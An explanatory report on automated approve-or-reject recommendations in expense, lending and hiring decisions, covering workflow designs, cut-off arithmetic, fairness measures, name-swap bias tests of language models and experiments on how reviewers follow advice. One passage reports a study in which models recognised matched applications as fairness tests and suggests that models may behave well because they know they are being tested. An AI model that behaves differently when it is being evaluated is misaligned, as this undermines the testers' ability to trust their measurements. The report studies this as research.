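# Automated approve-or-reject recommendations in high-stakes business decisions: fairness, accountability and human decision rights

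## What an approve-or-reject recommendation is, and who can hold the decision

Many business decisions are a choice between yes and no, such as whether a bank grants a loan, an employer interviews an applicant or an insurer pays a claim. In many companies, software now examines the record first and returns a recommendation. This can be the word "approve" or "reject", or a score or colour that staff treat as meaning one of those words. Sometimes a person sees the recommendation and then decides the case, but if nobody does, the recommendation is effectively the decision.

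The company that supplies the software (the vendor) is usually not the company that uses it to decide cases (the deployer). The reviewer is the deployer's employee or contractor who sees the recommendation and can accept or change it. Reviewers often have no say in buying the software or writing its instructions.

Lenders have used credit scores for decades, so the basic idea of automated recommendations is old. Language models have widened the range of records that software can handle to include scanned receipts, written justifications and contracts as well as rows of numbers.

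### One expense claim

Copilot Studio is a Microsoft product that lets a company's staff build automated workflows. Its AI approvals feature adds a stage in which a language model returns "Approved" or "Rejected" with a rationale, according to Microsoft's *FAQ for AI Approvals*. Microsoft's training exercise *Expense Claims Agent with Approvals (Human-in-the-Loop)* follows a single claim from the form to the final email.

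An employee files an expense claim by entering a date, an amount of €343, the category "Meals" and the reason "Team bonding", then uploading a receipt. The workflow fetches the company's expense policy and passes it to the model with the claim and receipt. The workflow's builder has specified four grounds for rejection: a date outside the policy's effective period, a category the policy does not allow, a missing or unclear receipt, and an amount above any of the policy's limits. Any one of them is enough, and the model must name each ground it relied on. If the model approves the claim, the workflow checks the amount. Claims of €300 or less are approved without going to a manager. Larger claims go to a manager, who approves or rejects them, and the employee then gets an email with the outcome.

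The manager therefore reviews the €343 claim only if the model has approved it, and nobody reviews a €250 claim. Claims of any size that the model rejects also go unreviewed, because the exercise keeps the default setting described in Microsoft's *Multistage and AI approvals in agent flows (preview)*, under which a rejection by an AI stage ends the request. As a result, the manager can catch mistaken approvals but not mistaken rejections.

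The model may also fail to reach an answer. Microsoft gives the example of a $400 expense under instructions to approve anything below $500 and reject anything above $300. The stage returns "Analysis failed", and by default the request moves on to the next stage. That is a sensible fallback if a person handles the next stage. In the training exercise, the €300 condition comes next, so on a literal reading of the defaults, a €200 claim that the model could not judge would be approved.

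A longer example in the same documentation puts a second AI stage after the manager. Once the manager approves an expense above $5,000, the model checks it against the budget. If the model rejects it, its decision overrides the manager's approval and the request ends as rejected. No step in the workflow requires anyone to look at the result.

Microsoft nevertheless says the routing settings keep humans "always in control". This is true of whoever builds the workflow, who can send any outcome to a human stage. A manager reviewing a claim has only as much control as the builder allows. In a notice to customers, republished by the IT services firm itelio, Microsoft states more precisely that makers (the people who build workflows) decide whether approvals are automatic or whether humans can veto them.

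As far as public sources show, the feature is still in preview. Microsoft announced it on 3 September 2025. The notice on itelio's site gave 28 October 2025 as the general release date, but Microsoft then postponed the release without naming a new date. On 30 March 2026 the documentation still labelled the feature as a preview and warned that preview features "aren't meant for production use". Microsoft's release plan for October 2025 to March 2026 does not list AI approvals, and neither does its plan for April to September 2026, as it stood in June. We can therefore use the feature to see how such a workflow fits together, but not yet to judge how well one performs in ordinary use.

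### Four arrangements

The same "Approved" output has very different effects depending on what the deployer has connected it to. The quickest way to tell the arrangements apart is to ask what happens if no person acts.

| Arrangement | If no person acts | What a reviewer must do to disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | The recommendation takes effect | Reopen the case afterwards, if the deployer allows it |
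| Split authority | Some cases close and others wait | Enter a different decision, but only in the cases that wait |
| Advisory, with the answer already filled in | The case waits for a sign-off | Change the answer, then sign off |
| Advisory, with no default | The case waits for a decision | Enter a decision that differs from the recommendation |

Deployers can split authority between the system and people in several ways. Microsoft's expense exercise splits it by outcome and amount. ServiceNow's *Intelligent approvals*, documentation that the workflow-software company updated in September 2026, describes a split by clarity. The model compares each request with the deployer's written policy, approves or rejects the clear cases itself, and passes the ambiguous ones to people. The weakness of this design is that the model also decides which cases are clear, so no reviewer sees a request that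 it misreads and treats as clear. A deployer can also let the system approve cases on its own and leave every rejection to a person, which protects applicants better than it protects the deployer.

An advisory recommendation can come with the answer already filled in, as in some access reviews. SailPoint sells software that controls which employees can open which systems, and its customers' reviewers periodically check those permissions. According to SailPoint's *How Automatic Approvals Work*, an item with a "thumbs up" recommendation moves automatically from the reviewer's Open tab to the Review tab, already marked "Approved". The reviewer can change that answer and has to sign off before the review is complete. Formally, a person decides every item. But agreeing requires only the final sign-off, while reversing an approval sends the item back to the Open tab with the unfinished work. The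 reviewer can filter the list to show only the automatic approvals, but this helps only reviewers who choose to check them.

When there is no default decision, the reviewer sees the recommendation beside an empty decision field. A builder can set up Microsoft's feature this way by sending both approvals and rejections from the AI stage to a human stage. Microsoft recommends that the workflow reach a human stage for financial transactions, legal decisions, personnel actions and compliance-critical processes. However, the feature's default setting ends a request at the first AI rejection. If a builder adds a manager at the end without changing that setting, the manager reviews only the requests that the AI approved.

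In both advisory arrangements, the reviewer holds the decision right, which is the recognised authority to settle the case, even against the recommendation. A decision that departs from the recommendation is an override. How often reviewers override recommendations is an empirical question, and the law has its own tests for whether a person really made the decision.

A person can hold the right to decide without controlling the outcome. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, called that right formal authority and that control real authority. In their economic model, a boss can always overrule a subordinate's proposal. With probability *E*, the boss has learned enough to choose independently. Otherwise, if the subordinate is informed (probability *e*), the boss accepts the proposal for fear of picking something worse. The subordinate therefore has real authority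 with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. A boss with too many cases or too little time has a low *E* and so gives up more real authority. In this model, rubber-stamping is reasonable when the boss knows less than the subordinate and the two want roughly similar things.

The comparison with a subordinate is loose, because software has no career to advance, but the point about information still applies. In the expense exercise, the model receives the policy, the form and the receipt. The message that Microsoft has the builder write for the manager contains the employee's name, the amount and the stated reason, but not the receipt or the model's rationale. The manager has the formal authority to reject the €343 claim but very little information on which to base that decision.

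### Wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections

A decision is wrongful if it rejects a case that met the proper standard or approves one that did not. The proper standard may differ from the builder's instruction, and Microsoft warns that AI can "confidently execute flawed instructions". A sample instruction in its documentation is to reject a request if the expense category is missing. A model following this instruction will reject an honest claim that lacks a category, and it cannot write back to ask for the category, as a human clerk probably would. Whether that rejection is wrongful depends on whether the company means to refuse incomplete claims or only to have them completed, which cannot be settled by testing the model against its instruction.

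The deployer bears most of the harm from a wrongful approval. It reimburses a false expense, loses the money it lent, or signs a supplier that cannot deliver. A wrongly approved loan can also leave the borrower with a debt they had no realistic way to repay, and when a reviewer wrongly confirms an employee's access to a database, the people whose details are in it share the risk.

A wrongful rejection mainly harms the person or firm that applied. The deployer also loses a good customer or a capable employee, but it seldom finds out, because nobody observes how a rejected applicant would have turned out. A lender's accounts, for example, show its bad loans but not the good borrowers it turned away.

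This can shape a threshold even when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose a lender earns €1,000 on each loan that is repaid and loses €9,000 on each loan that is not. Lending breaks even when the chance of repayment is 90 per cent, since 0.9 × 1,000 equals 0.1 × 9,000. If 100 applicants each have an 85 per cent chance of repaying, lending to all of them would bring in about €85,000 and lose about €135,000. The lender therefore refuses them all, including the 85 or so who would have repaid, and its calculation leaves out what those people lose by going without the loan. None of these rejections is wrongful by the lender's standard of a 90 per cent chance of repayment, but about 85 are wrongful if the standard is whether the applicant would have repaid.

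### What makes a record high-stakes

An approve-or-reject decision is high-stakes when it affects a person's income, housing, credit, health or legal position in a way that is hard to reverse. The same software could process a mortgage application and an expense claim for a team dinner, but a wrong rejection of the dinner claim is much easier to correct. An employee whose receipt was too blurred can photograph it again and get the money a week late. A buyer who wins an appeal against a mortgage refusal may find that the house has gone to someone else, and a patient whose insurer approves a treatment on appeal has still gone weeks without it.

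Microsoft draws a similar line for AI approvals, which it intends for expense claims, purchase orders, invoices, travel requests, vendor applications, document checks and time off. It says that it did not design the system for decisions that affect "health, safety, finances, or legal status", such as insurance claims, medical authorizations, loan approvals and immigration determinations, which in its view require human judgment and accountability. It recognizes that customers may try the feature for hiring, performance reviews and customer eligibility, but says that it did not design the feature for these uses or cover them in its impact assessment. Read literally, "finances" would also rule out expense claims, but the examples make the intention clear enough. Microsoft offers all of this as advice, asking customers to consider these principles when they choose a use and leaving them to work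 out their own legal obligations.

Microsoft's other material on insurance is less cautious. *Use Copilot Studio to create a claim settlement agent*, which the company labels a demonstration scenario, describes an agent on the same platform that scores insurance claims, checks them against policy terms and health databases, and then "auto-approves, escalates, or routes" them. Microsoft also used an insurance claim as its example when it introduced the staged workflows on which AI approvals now run, before it had added any AI stage. Yet it has named insurance claim assessments among the processes where human oversight is often still necessary. These positions can be reconciled because the claim settlement agent is a separate design from AI approvals, and automatic rejection is not among its listed outcomes. It pays simple claims and passes the rest along. The difference that matters to a policyholder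 is that an AI approval stage on its default settings can refuse a claim with no person involved.

A list of permitted uses is only a rough guide to stakes, because the stakes vary between cases in the same category. Microsoft lists both vendor applications and leave requests as routine work. But a small supplier that sells mostly to one buyer can lose most of its income if its application is rejected, and a refusal of leave for a funeral can't be corrected after the funeral has taken place.

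## How the recommendation is produced and how its fairness is measured

Software usually recommends approval or rejection by applying fixed rules, comparing a statistical score with a cut-off, or having a language model check documents against written criteria. Deployers often combine these methods. Microsoft's expense exercise, for example, has a language model read the claim and then applies a fixed €300 rule to the amount.

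### Fixed rules

A fixed rule uses structured fields, such as a date, an amount or a licence number, and gives the same answer whenever the values are the same. An employer's rule might reject any applicant for a nursing post who has no current nursing licence. Anyone can read such a rule and check whether the software applied it correctly, and a rejected applicant can find out which condition they failed.

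Rules can go wrong in cases their author did not foresee. A rule that requires a current licence on record will reject a nurse whose renewal is still in the post or whose licence number was mistyped. Rules can also exclude one group more than another without mentioning that group. A rule against career gaps of more than a year will reject more women than men wherever women take most of the parental leave.

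### Statistical scores and the cut-off

A credit scorecard uses facts about an applicant, such as income, debts and repayment history, to estimate how likely that person is to repay. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) describes how a lender builds the scorecard from the records of past borrowers and uses it to accept or reject new applicants.

Where the split falls depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the chance that an applicant repays, *G* the lender's gain if they do and *L* its loss if they don't. Approving the loan is worth *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, and rejecting it is worth nothing. Approval therefore pays when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which rearranges to:

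*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

For the lender described earlier, with a gain of €1,000 and a loss of €9,000, this again gives a cut-off of 0.9. The table shows four applicants, with repayment chances of 96, 92, 85 and 78 per cent, as the lender's costs change.

| Lender's situation | Gain | Loss | Cut-off | Who gets the loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | €1,000 | €9,000 | 0.90 | 96%, 92% |
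| House prices fall, so a default costs more | €1,000 | €19,000 | 0.95 | 96% |
| Better collateral makes a default cheaper | €1,000 | €4,000 | 0.80 | 96%, 92%, 85% |
| A higher interest rate raises the gain | €3,000 | €9,000 | 0.75 | All four |

When house prices fall, the applicant with a 92 per cent chance of repaying moves from approval to rejection, although nothing in their record has changed. The last row is slightly too favourable, because a higher interest rate also makes the loan harder to repay, which lowers *p*.

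The lender could also count the applicant's losses by assigning a cost *C* to rejecting someone who would have repaid. Rejection then costs *pC* on average, and the cut-off drops to *L* / (*G* + *L* + *C*). If *C* is €1,000, the cut-off is about 0.82, and the applicant with an 85 per cent chance of repaying gets the loan. Counting the harm that a default does to the borrower adds to *L* and so raises the cut-off. The cut-off therefore depends partly on a non-statistical choice about whose losses to include.

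All of this assumes that the score is an accurate probability. If people with a score of 0.92 repay only 85 per cent of the time, the lender approves loans on which it loses money. The score can become inaccurate when the economy worsens, or when a new kind of customer starts to apply.

A score can also disadvantage a group that the record never mentions. For *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) deliberately built a biased loan predictor. One version was given the applicant's university but not their gender, and it marked down graduates of women's colleges.

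### Language models that read documents

A language model takes in the documents themselves, along with criteria written in ordinary prose. The deployer chooses whether it returns a single word, a score out of 100, a checklist or a ranking, and this choice matters a good deal.

For *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) built 210 CVs for 14 jobs in India. For each job, they started with a CV that had every required qualification, then removed up to three of these or added up to three that the employer preferred but did not require. Four open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, evaluated each CV 20 times.

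Scores out of 100 reflected changes to the CVs most reliably, and shortlist-or-reject answers least reliably. For a software engineering job, the average score from the model MiniMax-M3 fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the CV lost three required qualifications. The model still shortlisted that CV every time, so an employer who saw only the recommendation would not have known that any qualifications were missing.

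Asking the models for a checklist helped only partly. All four reliably detected added qualifications, but their detection rate for missing requirements ranged from 26 per cent for MiniMax-M3 to 87 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Many approval policies depend on detecting missing items. A missing receipt is probably easier to spot than missing database experience, but a deployer would need to test that on its own records.

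A language model's score is not a probability either, so a deployer cannot compare it with *L* / (*G* + *L*). Roy and colleagues worked out which score best separated each model's own "shortlist" answers from its "reject" answers. This cut-off was 53 for one model, 56 for another and 73 for the other two, so a CV with a score of 60 would pass with two of the models and fail with the other two. A deployer that changes models but keeps its old cut-off may unintentionally change who gets through.

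Rankings have a different weakness in that the order of the candidates affects the result. When the four models compared two CVs, all of them picked the stronger one more often if it came second. Two of the models picked it less than half the time when it came first. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five other models in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* and found a small advantage for the first candidate in a list. Since the direction of the effect varies, no standard correction will work. The deployer has to shuffle the order or run each comparison both ways.

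### Why wrongful rejections are hard to see

Comparing each recommendation with what happened afterwards would reveal many of these failures, but deployers can do this only for the applicants they accepted. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) defines this "selective labels" problem as a situation in which the outcome (the "label") is visible only after certain decisions.

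Suppose a lender approves 1,000 applicants, of whom 950 repay, and rejects another 1,000, of whom 700 would have repaid. Its records show repayment outcomes only for those it approved, so it appears to be right 95 per cent of the time. Across all 2,000 applicants, it made the right decision for 1,250, or 62.5 per cent.

Kozodoi and colleagues explain that testing a scorecard on accepted applicants overstates its accuracy, because the lender already considered these applicants the safest. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which tests on approved borrowers systematically misrepresented both accuracy and fairness for the whole pool of applicants.

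One remedy, which lenders call reject inference, is to estimate how rejected applicants would have behaved. Kozodoi and colleagues found that this improved scorecards only modestly. Allowing for the missing outcomes when testing a scorecard helped more, and using such a test to decide how many applicants to accept raised profit by about 8 per cent.

The researchers could check their methods because they had a rare sample of loans that a lender had approved at random. Such a sample shows directly whether applicants the lender would usually reject repay their loans, but it is expensive. With the gain and loss used above, each loan to someone with a 70 per cent chance of repaying costs the lender €2,000 on average.

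Human overrides can make the gap in the data harder to fill. If staff reject applicants because of court judgments that the scorecard does not include, those applicants differ from the accepted ones in a way the record doesn't show. Rejected expense claims are easier to assess. A receipt is genuine or false whatever the company decides, so an auditor can check a sample of them.

### Measures of fairness

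Some measures of fairness need only the decisions, while others need the outcomes that rejection hides.

| Measure | What should be equal across groups | Does it need the outcomes of rejected applicants? |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate ratio | The share of applicants approved | No |
| Conditional demographic parity | The share approved among applicants with similar relevant qualifications | No |
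| Equal error rates | The share approved among people who would meet the standard, and the share approved among people who would not | Yes |
| Calibration | The share who would meet the standard among people with the same score | Yes, for scores below the cut-off |

The selection-rate ratio is one group's approval rate divided by the highest approval rate of any group. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) gives the example of an employer who selects four of ten men and three of ten women. The ratio is 0.3 / 0.4, or 0.75.

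The ratio of 0.75 in the example is below four-fifths, the threshold in a US rule of thumb for employee selection. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) reprints the regulation, under which federal enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Under the regulation, a smaller difference may also count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and evidence from very small numbers may be unreliable. In the example, selecting one more woman would raise the ratio to 1.

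US courts prefer tests of statistical significance to the 0.8 threshold. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, add that the threshold reflects American practice and may not suit the EU. So a ratio of 0.75 is a reason to investigate, but even 0.85 does not prove that the recommendations are fair.

The ratio also doesn't reflect who was qualified. Conditional demographic parity is meant to correct this by comparing only similar applicants, such as women and men with the same licence and experience. But someone has to choose which characteristics must match. If a lender compared only applicants from the same university, the figures would not show the penalty for attending a women's college.

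Unlike approval rates, equal error rates and calibration depend on whether the recommendations were right. For the reasons already given, a deployer usually cannot calculate either from its own records. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise notes that approval rates can be compared directly, while comparing outcomes among accepted people misses any disparity among those rejected.

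Even with perfect records, the two measures generally conflict when the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of people who would meet the standard. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) notes that a body of research studies such conflicts. A small example shows why they arise.

For example, a CV screener gives every applicant in two groups a high or a low score. In both groups, 80 per cent of high scorers and 20 per cent of low scorers would do the job well, so the score is calibrated. The employer approves the high scorers.

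| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High scorers | 500 (400 suitable, 100 unsuitable) | 200 (160 suitable, 40 unsuitable) |
| Low scorers | 500 (100 suitable, 400 unsuitable) | 800 (160 suitable, 640 unsuitable) |
| Base rate | 50% | 32% |
| Suitable people approved | 80% | 50% |
| Unsuitable people approved | 20% | 6% |

A suitable person in group B has a much lower chance of approval than a suitable person in group A, although the score means the same thing for both. The employer could fix this by also approving 60 per cent of group B's low scorers. That would raise the approval rate for suitable people in group B to 80 per cent, but also raise the rate for unsuitable people from 6 to 62 per cent, compared with 20 per cent in group A.

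A better screener might approve 80 per cent of suitable people and 20 per cent of unsuitable people in both groups. In group A it would approve 400 suitable people and 100 unsuitable ones, so 80 per cent of its approvals would be right. In group B it would approve 256 suitable people and 136 unsuitable ones, so only 65 per cent would be right, and an approval would be a less reliable sign of suitability. This conflict between equal error rates and equally reliable approvals disappears only if the base rates are equal or the screener makes no mistakes.

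This matters for lending because applicants' recorded credit risk differs between groups. According to *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, minority applicants for US mortgages tend to have lower credit scores and higher leverage than white applicants, and automated underwriting systems that receive no information about race approve them less often. The paper attributes most of the gap in denials to risk factors like these. This is evidence against the idea that lenders mostly treat identical applicants differently, but it does not explain why the risk factors differ or establish whether a lender should accept the resulting gap.

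### How review changes the ratio

The ratio of approval rates can differ between the recommendations and the final decisions. If a system approves 60 of 100 applicants in group A and 45 of 100 in group B, the ratio is 0.75. If reviewers then look at the rejections and approve 10 per cent of group A's 40 and 20 per cent of group B's 55, they add 4 and 11 approvals. The final approval rates are 64 and 56 per cent, and the ratio rises to 0.875.

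| Share of rejections that reviewers overturn | Group A approved | Group B approved | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 45% | 0.75 |
| 10% in A, 20% in B | 64% | 56% | 0.875 |
| 10% in both | 64% | 50.5% | 0.79 |
| 20% in A, 10% in B | 68% | 50.5% | 0.74 |

If the reviewers swap their override rates for the two groups, the ratio falls to 0.74 and the gap grows from 15 to 17.5 percentage points. Equal override rates narrow the gap a little because group B has more rejections to overturn. In this example, review lowers the ratio whenever the override rate for group B is less than about 55 per cent of the rate for group A.

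The result also depends on which cases reach a reviewer. In Microsoft's expense exercise, the manager sees only approvals. If the reviewers here saw only approvals and turned down 10 per cent of them in each group, the rates would be 54 and 40.5 per cent, and the ratio would stay at 0.75. An audit of the recommendations alone would give 0.75 in all of these scenarios. None of the ratios measures whether the reviewers approved the right people.

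### Tests that change only a name

Researchers can test a model without the missing outcomes by giving it the same application twice, changing only the applicant's name or stated group. If the answers differ consistently, the change must be the cause. These tests involve no reviewer, so they measure the recommendation and not the final decision.

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) is an influential early test of mortgage decisions. It combined each of 1,000 real US loan applications with two racial labels and three credit scores, making 6,000 prompts. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often when the label was "Black" than when it was "White", and suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. The approval gap was about as large as the effect of a 120-point drop in credit score. Instructing the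 model to "use no bias" removed the approval gap and cut the interest-rate gap by about 60 per cent.

A real lender would probably not put an applicant's race in the prompt. When Bowen and colleagues replaced the racial labels with names, the approval gap shrank to 1.3 points. They also tested the labels on seven other models available in April 2024, and all seven suggested higher interest rates for Black applicants.

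*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (Cook and Kazinnik, 2025) reports similar tests on open models from July 2024, with less uniform results. At low credit scores, one model offered Black applicants higher interest rates but assigned higher confidence to approving them.

Later tests have mostly found small gaps or none. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave 1,500 matched pairs of invented mortgage applications to Google's Gemma-3-12B. The model approved 27.27 per cent of those with typically white names and 27.13 per cent of those with typically Black names. Only 22 pairs received different answers, and these split 12 to 10. Two other open models also treated the groups alike.

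In one hiring study, the oldest language model favoured white and male applicants, while most newer models favoured Black and female applicants. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on whether to call applicants for a phone screen, using 24,024 pairs of profiles for each model. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points and men by 1.92. Of the 13 models from 2024 or later, nine favoured Black names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, and four showed no clear difference. Ten of the twelve newer models tested for gender favoured women, in one case by 5.80 points.

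Gao and colleagues interpret this as a reversal between generations of models. They may be right, but the older generation is a single model, and the task seems to matter as well as the model's age. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap in favour of Black names in their hiring test, yet it was among the models that showed no gap on mortgages. A deployer therefore can't assume that a model that shows no gap on loan files will also show none on CVs.

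In the broadest recent test, Vohra and Ravikiran sent five models 40,726 requests covering hiring, lending and medical triage. The models were Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and the open-weight Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the shortlisting rate was 56 per cent and differed by 0.2 percentage points between Black and white names. Being listed first gave an advantage about as large as any difference between groups.

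Models may behave well in a fairness test because they recognise it as a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models identical applications side by side under different names, and later asked what the request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89 per cent of the time. The researchers also hid the comparison among applications of varying quality, and the models then gave that answer only 2 per cent of the time. There was still no significant gap between the names. However, the ranking results for lending and triage were too imprecise to rule out a penalty as large as the one an earlier study reported for charitable aid.

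Averages can also hide erratic treatment of individuals. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (*Bias in the Tails*, 2026) had four models write nearly a million CV summaries, varying only the candidate's name. The factual sentences stayed largely stable, but the sentence assessing the candidate's fit for the job changed more, mainly in a minority of extreme cases. No group consistently gained or lost.

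Roy and colleagues saw something similar when they compared Indian surnames associated with protected castes and tribes with other surnames. They found no significant overall effect, but GPT-OSS-120B gave the same weakened IT CV a score of 55 under one name and 78 under another, a difference that could decide the outcome for the applicant with the lower score. The researchers picked out such cases after seeing the results, and some ran in the opposite direction, so they are not evidence of bias against a group.

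A more basic limit of name tests is that the two files differ only in the applicant's name. If a model marks down graduates of women's colleges, it lowers both files' scores equally and passes the test. Finding that kind of disadvantage requires data on real applicants.

Kaya and Bogers used data from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where a recommender system proposes candidates to recruiters. Across 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025, women appeared among its top recommendations at 0.70 times the rate of men. They suggest that the system may have learned from a period when recruiters could still see candidates' names and photographs. However, they compared the recommendations with every CV available online, not just those suited to each vacancy, so part of the gap may come from which jobs employers were trying to fill.

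## What reviewers do with a recommendation

Recruiters at Jobindex can contact the candidates the system suggests, search for others or skip its list, so the ratio among the people they contact may differ from the 0.70 in the top recommendations. The effect of any advisory recommendation likewise depends on what the reviewer does with it.

Reviewers can rely on a system's recommendations too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence points against it, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to disregard the output even when following it would give better results. A high rate of agreement is not enough to diagnose either. If a system is right 95 per cent of the time and a reviewer accepts 95 per cent of its recommendations, the reviewer may be rejecting all of the wrong recommendations or none.

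### Recruiters and bankers in Italy and Germany

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose between applicants whose performance the researchers had already measured.

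The applicants were 528 members of the public. Each spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, as a stand-in for work. To simulate borrowing, each also received 100 units of experimental currency, worth about €4.30, which an investment turned into 300. They then chose how much to return to the lender. On average they got 61 sums right and returned 108 units.

The researchers used these results to train two kinds of model. The "generic" AI used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. The "fair" AI left out gender and nationality, which lowered measured accuracy from about 91 per cent to about 85 per cent. Both figures may be too high, because the researchers did not test the models on a separate set of applicants.

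Of the professionals, 460 decided without AI, 474 used the fair AI and 477 used the generic one. Each picked one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The screen showed plus and minus signs beside each characteristic and an overall grade for each applicant. Reviewers with the generic AI had read that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. A recruiter earned 4 units for every sum that one of their chosen applicants had got right, and a banker received whatever one of their chosen borrowers had returned.

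Reviewers made little use of the grades. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they picked that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. They followed the fair AI and the generic AI equally often. Most would have earned significantly more by following either AI every time, but the reviewers with AI earned no more than those without it. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that these reviewers showed algorithm aversion.

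The grades still changed who got picked. Without AI, reviewers favoured women over men with otherwise similar profiles. This preference disappeared when reviewers used the fair AI, while those using the generic AI, which graded men much higher, discriminated against women. Reviewers also favoured Germans without AI. The fair AI did not reduce that bias, and reviewers using the generic AI also discriminated against Italians.

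Advice that changes few decisions can still reverse a bias if the changes all go in the same direction. Suppose a reviewer working alone picks the woman in 52 out of 100 pairs of one man and one woman. If the grades persuade the reviewer to switch to the man in five of those 52, the reviewer picks the woman in only 47 pairs, and the slight advantage shifts to men.

Before seeing any applicants, the reviewers stated which characteristics they valued. Sixty per cent preferred Germans, and both German and Italian reviewers tended to prefer their own nationality. These preferences also affected their choices, about equally in all three groups. This is mildly reassuring, because the researchers had worried that a prejudiced reviewer might use a fair grade as a baseline and discriminate more precisely.

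The experiment's main limit for this report is that reviewers chose between two applicants instead of approving or rejecting one. They couldn't turn both down, so we can't calculate an approval rate or a wrongful rejection rate from the experiment. Overriding the system also feels different when a loan officer approves an application marked "reject", because the officer has visibly gone against the system and may have to explain a default later, whereas picking the other applicant from a pair looks like an ordinary choice. The 55 per cent figure therefore does not mean that bankers would override 45 per cent of loan recommendations.

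### Biased advice on evenly matched CVs

In an American experiment, people followed biased recommendations much more closely. For *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues recruited 575 US residents online and paid each of them $8.65, regardless of their choices. The results cover the 528 who gave usable data. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were white, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's experimental group. These four were about equally qualified, and all had men's names. The fifth was plainly unsuitable, to check that participants were paying attention.

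The participants first chose candidates without any recommendations. They then saw three more sets of CVs with simulated AI recommendations, which were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderate bias matched the rates at which three real language models had ranked white candidates above others. In the severe condition, the system recommended both candidates from one racial group and neither from the other.

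Because participants had to pick three of the four suitable candidates, every valid list contained two people from one group and one from the other. The researchers measured how often white candidates were the majority. The figures here are for high-status jobs, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner.

| Recommendations seen | Lists with a white majority |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Neutral | 49% |
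| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 75% |
| Severely biased towards white candidates | 90% |
| Moderately biased against white candidates | 25% |
| Severely biased against white candidates | 9% |

With moderate bias, participants' choices almost matched the recommendations, which favoured white candidates about 74 per cent of the time. With severe bias, participants followed the recommendations slightly less closely. If 90 per cent of participants' lists of three contain two white candidates and 10 per cent contain one, a white candidate has a 95 per cent chance of selection and another candidate a 55 per cent chance, a selection-rate ratio of about 0.58. The system's own ratio was zero, but much of the improvement arises because participants had to pick three people when the system had recommended only two.

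A low opinion of the system gave participants only limited protection from its influence. Those who called its recommendations poor were still 44.6 per cent less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when it recommended only non-white candidates. Previous hiring experience made no clear difference. Wilson and colleagues excluded 345 of the 2,300 responses because the participant had picked the unsuitable candidate, so complete inattention is unlikely to explain the results.

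This is not quite automation bias as defined above. The four suitable candidates were evenly matched, so a participant who accepted the recommendations ignored no evidence in the CVs. Because each choice was defensible on its own, an employer who reviewed the decisions one at a time would probably miss the discrimination, which appears only across the choices as a whole.

An older experiment provides better evidence of automation bias, because its questions had right answers. Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, showed online workers eight short biographies and asked which four people held a given occupation, such as surgeon. The workers saw a model's four picks but could ignore them. When a model based on word counts picked the wrong people, the workers made the same wrong picks 70 to 81 per cent of the time. They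 repeated the wrong picks of a neural network of similar accuracy 50 to 66 per cent of the time.

The screen was identical in both cases and did not say which model had made the picks. Peng and colleagues suggest that people found the simpler model's reasoning easier to follow and so trusted it more. If so, the most dangerous mistakes are those that look plausible to a human reader. For surgeons, the simple model and the workers who used it each identified men correctly 16 percentage points more often than women. Workers without recommendations had a gap of only 6 points, which was not statistically significant.

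### Why the experiments disagree

The European professionals barely followed their AI, while the American participants followed theirs up to 90 per cent of the time. Neither team tested the differences between the two study designs one at a time, so any explanation is partly guesswork, though some fit the results better than others.

The tasks differed most in how much reason the reviewer had to disagree. In the European experiment, applicants differed in education, income and other traits. Reviewers had just written down which of these they cared about, and they saw their preferences in a table before they began. Someone who valued education could easily pick the better-educated applicant regardless of the grade. The American participants chose among equally suitable people, so the recommendation could serve as a tie-breaker.

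The form of the advice probably mattered too. A label saying the system recommends a candidate is easy to act on, especially when reviewers have four minutes for five CVs. The European screen split each grade into six parts, each of which reviewers could dispute.

Pay does not seem to explain the gap. The Europeans lost money by ignoring the AI, while the Americans received the same fee whatever they did, so pay should have led the Europeans to follow the advice more closely than the Americans. However, the Europeans got no running feedback on their results, so they may not have realised how much they were losing.

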